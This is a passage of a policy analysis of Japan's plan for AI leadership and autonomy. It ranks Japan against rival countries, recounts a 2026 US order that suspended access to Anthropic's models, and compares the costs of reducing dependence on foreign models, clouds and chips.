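The EU also has a lot of computing power. Oxford researchers cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that the United States, China and the EU together had over half of the world's most powerful data centres, though the count gives little indication of their size. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that an ambitious policy would shift about nine percentage points of the world's computing to Europe from the United States and one and a half from China. Much of the gain would come from American companies building in Europe, so Europe would not control all of it.

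Counting the European Union as a single contender does not improve its standing in models. Its best model would still be Mistral's, which was behind Motif 3 in August.

Whether to count the EU as one contender depends on what the ranking is for. It has one market, one AI law and shared supercomputers, and at the December summit Airbus, BMW, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens joined Mistral and ASML in planning common industrial projects. A company choosing where to sell can treat it as one place. But its members keep control of defence and intelligence, the Dutch government licenses ASML's most sensitive exports, and Paris and Berlin finance different national champions. Japan's aim appears in security documents, where the comparison is between governments that can direct their own resources in a crisis, so separate countries are the better unit. If officials in Tokyo did count the EU as one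 power, Japan could realistically aim no higher than fourth on most measures.

### Japan and its five main rivals

No source gives comparable figures for the AI chips in each of these countries, so the table substitutes each country's total number of servers, both ordinary and AI, and the size of its main national computing project.

| | Japan | South Korea | Britain | France | Emirates | India | Source and date |
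|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers of all kinds, millions | 2.2 | – | 2.7 | under 2.2 | – | under 2.2 | MUFG, 2026 |
| Main national project, H100-equivalents, planned | 243,000 | about 88,000 | – | – | 0.8–1.7 million | – | Calculated from Nvidia, July 2026 (Japan); Nam, October 2026 (South Korea); 김, December 2026 (Emirates) |
| Best domestic model, Artificial Analysis score | about 36 | 47 | below 47 | below 47 | below 47 | below 47 | Estimated from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 (Japan); Lee, August 2026 (others) |
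| Private AI investment in 2025, $ billion | 1.11 | 1.78 | 5.90 | 4.36 | under 0.97 | 4.09 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Leading authors and inventors, 2025 | 6,280 | 5,960 | 34,370 | 18,820 | 3,090 | 50,460 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Role in the chip supply chain | wafers, materials, equipment | high-bandwidth memory | processor designs (Arm) | specialised wafers | none at home | chip design for foreign firms | Industry estimates and company holdings, 2023–26 |

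Britain is third in servers, but that is weak evidence about AI. The Emirates ranks first of the six on planned projects, which could decide the real order. The countries outside the United States and China had perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. A single site of 840,000 would equal about a fifth of that, enough to change the order, so the ranking is not stable.

Rankings that mix existing and planned sites are worse. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts the whole world's capacity at 17.1 million, so the vendor evidently counted unbuilt data centres. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses only existing clusters from Epoch AI's incomplete dataset. Countries other than the United States and China together hold 11.6% of the computing power it counts,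 too little to rank the smaller ones reliably.

South Korea is third in models if Google DeepMind's work is counted as American. Its lead is large but recent. In June 吳 reported that LG had the highest-scoring model in South Korea, but by August LG was last of the four teams. Any of half a dozen laboratories, including Mistral, could take third place with one release. South Korea should be harder to displace if the frontier project succeeds.

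Britain's third place in private investment is more secure. Britain has attracted $34.1 billion since 2013, compared with $19.6 billion for Canada, the next country. Single-year figures are much less reliable. France was only $1.5 billion behind Britain in 2025, less than the French company Mistral raised in its largest funding round, and Sweden's total fell from $4.3 billion to $0.97 billion in a year. Japan was 14th in 2025, two places below South Korea.

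India is third in researchers if China, which Zeki leaves out, is among the top two. Germany is only 1,940 people behind. If both countries kept losing people at the 2025 rate and nothing else changed, Germany would catch up in

1,940 ÷ (16.9 − 2.4) ≈ 134 months

or about 11 years. In practice, the number of new graduates will matter much more.

China is not second in the chip row, so the row has no natural third place. Japan and South Korea are far ahead of the other four. South Korea earns more from AI because memory is a much larger market than photoresist or wafers, but Japan supplies more of the steps in chipmaking. This row changes more slowly than any other. The Emirates has an indirect stake through Mubadala, a state investor that owns most of GlobalFoundries, but GlobalFoundries is based in the United States and does not make the most advanced chips.

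### Reactions abroad

Japan's aim has drawn little public response. None of its main rivals' governments appears to have commented in the ten days after the draft became known. In South Korea, which has most reason to object, 김 surveyed competitors nine days after the draft became known and grouped Japan with India as countries developing their own models. 김 also described Sawara, Sakana AI's planned model family, and the new defence subsidiary the company announced on November 30. The Korean debate is much more about keeping up with American and Chinese models than about staying ahead of Japan.

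China's state media have harshly criticized the security documents but said almost nothing about the AI passage. The Global Times item that 新浪财经 carried on November 26 reported the AI aim without comment. On December 5, 李 cited analysts who called the whole revision a serious threat to regional peace and stability. In June, before the AI aim was public, China Military's *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026) described the revision as a redesign of Japan's military capabilities and strategic position. It also cited the Chinese Foreign Ministry's complaint that Japan was eroding its constitutional limits.

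Beijing has little to dispute in a goal that leaves China in second place. South Korea, Britain and the others also have little to answer, because the goal has no date or measure. That could change when the Cabinet adopts the documents, especially if the final text names a rank or sets out Japan's role in the Indo-Pacific, where South Korea and India also have ambitions.

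## What AI autonomy would require

A US government order could stop a Japanese bank from using the AI it already has, whereas a better model from South Korea or France could lower Japan's rank but would not interrupt the bank's access. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and customers in Japan and everywhere else lost them for nearly three weeks. The November draft also aims to reduce Japan's reliance on other countries' AI, which would leave Japan better prepared for such an order.

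### Three meanings of autonomy

In its July plan, the Cabinet Office combines autonomy (being able to choose AI and keep it running) with indispensability (being hard to replace) under the name open "AI Sovereignty". "Open" means sharing the work with like-minded countries. The Cabinet Office sets its highest standard for government, defence and critical infrastructure, where it wants more control over computing, data, models and applications, and wants them to keep running through disruptions.

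AI autonomy can mean different things, the most ambitious of which is making everything at home. The ruling party rejected this in April as "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism", and no country could do it today, since even the United States gets its best chips from Taiwan.

Autonomy can also mean the ability to switch suppliers. An organisation is autonomous in a given task if it can move to another supplier before the interruption does serious damage. A ministry that uses AI to draft letters can manage without it for a month, but a bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud may have only minutes. The Cabinet Office mostly has this meaning in mind, and suggests managing and coordinating several models so that work can continue.

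Autonomy requires reliable middleware as well as spare models. Middleware is the software that organises a company's data so that AI can use it, and if it stops working, the company cannot feed its records to any model. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan warned in its white paper that a few foreign firms are coming to dominate middleware, and it called domestic alternatives urgent.

Finally, a country might be autonomous because it is too useful to cut off. The Cabinet Office expects Japan's strengths in supply chains and infrastructure to increase its "negotiating power". This kind of autonomy would cost Japan the least because it already makes the wafers and materials, but it depends on how another government judges its own interests.

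### The cut-off of June 2026

Japan first experienced restricted access in April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners Anthropic named when it launched this programme, Project Glasswing, were American companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, plus the Linux Foundation, with no Japanese organisations among them. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) links the arrival of such models to the government's decision to revise its AI plan after only six months.

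On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and early Saturday morning in Tokyo, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls.

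Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the United States for an explanation, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). Banks had good reason to worry because criminals with a powerful model could search their systems for weaknesses, and the banks had lost the best tool for finding those weaknesses first. The chair of Japan's banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI became a serious threat, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reported on June 18. South Korea's government and companies also lost access to Mythos, even though they had joined Glasswing, as 최 (2026) reports in *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄*.

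American organisations regained access to Mythos first. Washington approved access for more than 100 companies and institutions on June 26, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Washington lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos access to its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Amari (2026) reports in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* that by August, Japanese banks were working with Anthropic and Google to use frontier models for cyberdefence.

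The United States could do the same again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order when he lifted it, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. He lifted it after Anthropic agreed to three conditions, none related to Japan: looking for security risks, reporting malicious activity and cooperating with the government on future models.

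The order also suggests that being indispensable offers a country limited protection. It covered the Dutch, whose company ASML makes all the world's EUV scanners, and the Taiwanese, whose factories make nearly all the best AI chips. Both are harder to replace than Japan. Their leverage didn't protect them from a hurried decision about a security flaw, though leverage might work better against deliberate pressure, when the other government has to weigh retaliation.

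### GENAI and the defence ministry's vision

The Cabinet Office calls GENAI, the government's in-house AI system, an embodiment of AI Sovereignty, because officials can use it without relying too much on one company or foundation model. The Digital Agency began testing it on its own staff in May 2025. It ran in Amazon's cloud with models from Anthropic and Amazon, and that October the agency announced it would add OpenAI's. The seven domestic models chosen for trials in March 2026 widen the choice. An order like the one in June would therefore barely interrupt GENAI, but losing Amazon's cloud would stop it unless the agency had a copy ready elsewhere. The Cabinet Office plans to make GENAI open-source, mainly to help local governments adopt it, and this would also make it easier to run on a Japanese company's servers.

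A fallback for ordinary office work would be surprisingly cheap. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its Nvidia chips, which are close relatives of the H100, wrote about 1,850 tokens a second when answering users. Suppose that each of GENAI's 180,000 users had an open-weight model write 20,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly 15,000 English words:

180,000 × 20,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds = 125,000 tokens a second

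That takes about 68 chips. Allowing four times as many for reading documents and for busy hours brings the total to about 270. At $40,000 each, including servers, they would cost around $11 million. Noetra's first-year grant is more than 200 times as large. If each official used AI agents that wrote 50 times as much, the government would need about 13,500 chips, nearly the capacity of SoftBank's whole cluster.

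The Defence Ministry set out its Defence AI Vision on November 27, two days after the ruling party saw the outline of the security documents. The vision replaces a 2024 policy. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), the ministry wants its AI to work with allies' AI while Japan keeps the power to make its own decisions and manage critical data. It also wants to avoid depending too heavily on any one technology, product or vendor.

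日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026) gives the fullest account of how autonomy would work. The Defense Ministry states that autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan, and it will compare products on performance, safety and continuity of supply rather than nationality. It must still be able to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a foreign product. Officials will check whether they can move their data and specifications to another system when a contract ends. They will count the costs of running, updating and re-testing a system as well as its purchase price. For drones and logistics, the ministry will look for ways to keep operating when communications fail or the AI is unavailable.

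These rules are sensible and more concrete than anything in the July plan, but the ministry has left their budget and dates to a later action plan. Its first task is the basic one of listing what data it holds, where the data is kept, and who is responsible for it.

Working closely with American forces could conflict with independence from vendors, a problem the ruling party also listed in April. The easiest way to share a picture of a battle with American forces is to buy the software they use. Japan would then have strong military reasons to keep that software, even though its contracts would allow it to leave. The ministry plans to use allied and international data standards so that different systems can exchange data. This should help with maps and radar tracks, but a planning tool that both countries' staffs had trained on for years would be harder to replace.

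### Losing the model, then the cloud, then the chips

Suppose that Washington issued another order like June's, kept it in force for a year and widened it in steps.

The best model would be the first to become unavailable. In June every other Claude model stayed available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have built much around it. A model that firms had used for a year would be harder to give up. Most firms could switch to an older model within hours, but they would then spend weeks checking that their software still gave correct answers. Models from rival American companies might not be available either. According to Sobhan, OpenAI was then limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request.

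Japanese users could also turn to open-weight models, since nobody can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. These are good substitutes for routine security work. Anthropic found that China's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the report that led to the order. Open-weight models lag behind on harder tasks. When Japan's AI Safety Institute tested models on developing attack code, China's GLM-5.2 scored an average of 2.80 out of 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22, according to 日本時事新聞. Opus was weaker than the two models that Washington withdrew.

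Two Asian companies offered replacements while the June order was in force (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Tokyo's Sakana AI presented Fugu, its system for combining other developers' models, as a match for Fable 5 on benchmarks. China's 360 Security claimed that its tool for finding vulnerabilities rivalled Mythos. Fugu would get weaker if the order were extended to the American models it uses. Few Japanese banks would let a Chinese security company search their systems for vulnerabilities.

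Some work done with an AI model keeps its value after access to the model is withdrawn. If a bank uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw, the flaw stays fixed after the bank loses Mythos. A call centre that runs on Mythos gets no such lasting benefit. The government's plan to inspect its critical systems with frontier AI therefore creates less dependence than it seems, as long as the inspections happen soon.

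Losing the cloud would be far worse, because companies keep both their records and their AI there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the Japanese cloud market when the Fair Trade Commission studied it in 2022. Websites, payment services and government systems, including many that use no AI, would begin to fail the same day if the three had to stop serving Japanese customers. Programs on companies' own servers and in Japanese clouds would keep running.

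The United States has never imposed an order of that breadth on an ally, but there have been narrower cut-offs. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The United States has since sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, who is Japanese.

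Moving to another cloud is slow even with years of notice. Following a 2021 law, Japan's municipalities had until March 2026 to move 20 kinds of record-keeping to standardised systems, most of them in the cloud. At the end of 2025, about a quarter of the systems were running late. Only one of the central government's five approved cloud providers, Sakura Internet, is Japanese.

Japanese-owned chips could take over some of the AI work. SoftBank's cluster and the public ABCI 3.0 together equal about 20,000 H100s. If half of that capacity generated answers at DeepSeek's rate, it would produce about 1.6 trillion tokens a day, or some 23,500 for each of Japan's 68 million workers. That would be ample for chatbots but far too little for agents. The estimate assumes that both clusters drop all their other work and that SoftBank's cloud can keep running without support from Oracle, its software supplier.

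Losing access to new chips would stop nothing on the first day. The installed ones would keep running, and Nvidia says that they contain no kill switch. They would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would be

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

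and three quarters of the chips would still work after three years. The true loss is smaller, because technicians can clear many faults without replacing anything.

Japan's relative position would suffer much sooner. If the rest of the world's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, Japan's share would fall to about 16% of its present level in two years. Japan would have no good substitute in that time. AMD and Google are American, and in May 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break its export rules. The Japanese AI chips now in development will come late and in small numbers. Even Rapidus depends on American equipment and a process from IBM, so Washington would have some influence over Rapidus's chips too.

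Japan would have a year or two to respond to a ban on chips, but it would have to finish preparing for the loss of cloud services before a cutoff was ordered.

### Five ways to depend less

The costs in this table are rough estimates for comparing the options. The site for a frontier model is priced like SpaceX's Colossus 2.

| Option | Cost | Time | What Japan would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
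| Train a frontier model | about $36 billion for the site, then billions a year | three to five years | American chips and imported fuel |
| Adapt open-weight models | under $1 million of computing per run, tens of millions with staff and data | three to twelve months | other developers' next releases |
| Run foreign models in Japan | somewhat more than ordinary cloud service | months | the developer and its government |
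| Sign up several suppliers | testing and integration | weeks to months | American law, if all are American |
| Pool with allies | about $7 billion each if five countries share one site | five years or more | partners' consent and American chips |

Training a frontier model is the only option that could give Japan the best AI available under its own control. The site alone would cost 5.8 trillion yen, more than four and a half times METI's AI and chip budget for fiscal 2026. Its owner would have to replace much of the equipment every few years to keep up. If chip exports to Japan were banned, the country could keep using a finished model but might not be able to train its successor.

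Adapting a model costs little because someone else has paid for most of the training. Continuing to train a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time on 500 billion tokens of Japanese text takes about

6 × 32 billion × 500 billion ≈ 10²³ operations

The final training run would take about 67,000 hours on an H100 running at a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, or about 40% of its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic more common in training. At $3 an hour, that comes to around $200,000, though experiments, data and engineers' salaries cost far more. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so the government could archive every good open-weight model for even less, the price of a few hard disks.

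The best of these models are Chinese, which worries many Japanese customers. Downloaded weights cannot send data to Beijing by themselves, but they can contain faults that are hard to find. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ordinary requests, and in up to 27% when a request mentioned a subject sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. A bank can limit the danger by testing the code the model writes and keeping the model off the internet. It could also choose an American or European open-weight model, though it would be somewhat less capable.

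Japanese financial firms are already trying to run foreign models in Japan. Eight of them, including Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group and Meiji Yasuda Life, have joined NEC and Anthropic in a project described in Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*. NEC is to supply data centres and infrastructure in Japan for Claude, according to *日本八大金融集團攜手Anthropic Claude AI進軍金融業 安全可信成最大競爭優勢* (吳, 2026), which appeared ten days into the June cut-off. Local hosting helps the firms meet Japanese data rules, and the machines would keep working if an undersea cable broke. It would not have helped in June, because the order applied to users by nationality, wherever the machines were.

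吳 also notes that Japanese financial institutions use several models to spread their risk. Sumitomo Mitsui, for instance, has worked with OpenAI since 2024. This protects them well against ordinary breakdowns. Suppose that each supplier fails for its own reasons on 2% of days, and that an American order stops all American suppliers on another 1%. A customer with one American supplier would have no model on about 3% of days. With three, the figure would be

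0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02³ ≈ 1.0%

The two extra suppliers remove nearly all the ordinary risk but none of the political risk. Adding an open-weight model on the customer's own servers, which also fails on 2% of days, cuts the total risk to about 0.02%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one government can stop every supplier on the list.

Pooling resources with allies fits the November draft, which, according to Hung, proposes "collective resilience" with like-minded countries for rare earths. If five countries shared a site like Colossus 2, each would pay about 1.15 trillion yen, slightly less than METI's whole AI and chip budget. It would be hard to agree where to put the machines and who gets them in a crisis. Japan has some experience of joint projects, having agreed with Britain and Italy in 2022 to develop a fighter aircraft for delivery in 2035. A partnership that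 slow would be useless in AI, so a looser arrangement seems more promising, in which countries share data and tests and publish the weights of the models they train.

Most Japanese organisations would probably get the best value by combining several commercial suppliers with an adapted open-weight model on a machine that they or a Japanese company control. This combination is inadequate only for work that needs the best models, such as defending against an attacker who has them.

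### Is it worth the money?

The oldest objection to sovereign AI, that only giants can afford it, is right about frontier models but wrong about autonomy as a whole. In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in India that it was "totally hopeless" for a small, modestly funded team to compete with his company at training foundation models, though he added that they should try anyway. Nineteen months later DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek had a wealthy hedge fund behind it and thousands of Nvidia chips, so R1 is weak evidence that good models are cheap to train. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI lost more than Noetra can receive in five years. A fallback for the government's office work, however, would cost around $11 million and needs no frontier model.

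Others accept the aim but expect the government to waste the money. An advisory council to the Finance Ministry pointed out in April 2024 that Japan had committed 3.9 trillion yen to chip subsidies in three years, or 0.71% of GDP, compared with 0.21% in the United States. The concern about waste has a precedent in a METI project that spent about 15 billion yen over three years from 2007 to develop Japanese search technology. Google's position in Japan was just as strong afterwards.

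Supporters can cite the chip research association of 1976–80. The government paid around 40% of its cost, and Japanese firms went on to lead the world in memory chips. That project had advantages that Noetra lacks. Its five companies worked together on methods they all needed and then competed on products, and American firms were only slightly ahead.

Supporters also argue that a fallback is insurance, which can be worth buying even if it never earns anything. This is true, but the same argument could excuse almost any failure, so the government needs a way to tell whether the fallback would work. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) commits the government to updating the plan every year and tracking progress with suitable indicators. One good indicator would be how many hours a ministry or bank needs to restore its essential work after losing its main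 AI supplier. Organisations could measure this in a yearly drill, much as they practise for earthquakes.

A third group thinks the government is too comfortable relying on the United States. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Anthropic's models a "kill switch" and demanded AI sovereignty for the EU, while Japan asked for an explanation. Its response to the sanctions on Akane was similarly mild. The government promised her any necessary support but did not openly criticise President Trump, and critics called this weak, according to Japan Today's *Japan vows support for U.S.-sanctioned ICC head amid criticism of response*. The dependence also costs money. In 2024 Japan paid about 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad.

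In June, Washington cut off Japan's banks because Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in an American product, even though it had no quarrel with Japan. The usual argument for relying on American AI is that Japan already trusts the United States with its defence. American troops are stationed across the country, and its newest fighters need American parts and software. If relations ever became bad enough for Washington to cut off Japan's cloud services for a year, losing AI would be one of the smaller problems. This argument is fair for the most extreme case, but it doesn't address cutoffs that happen while relations are good.
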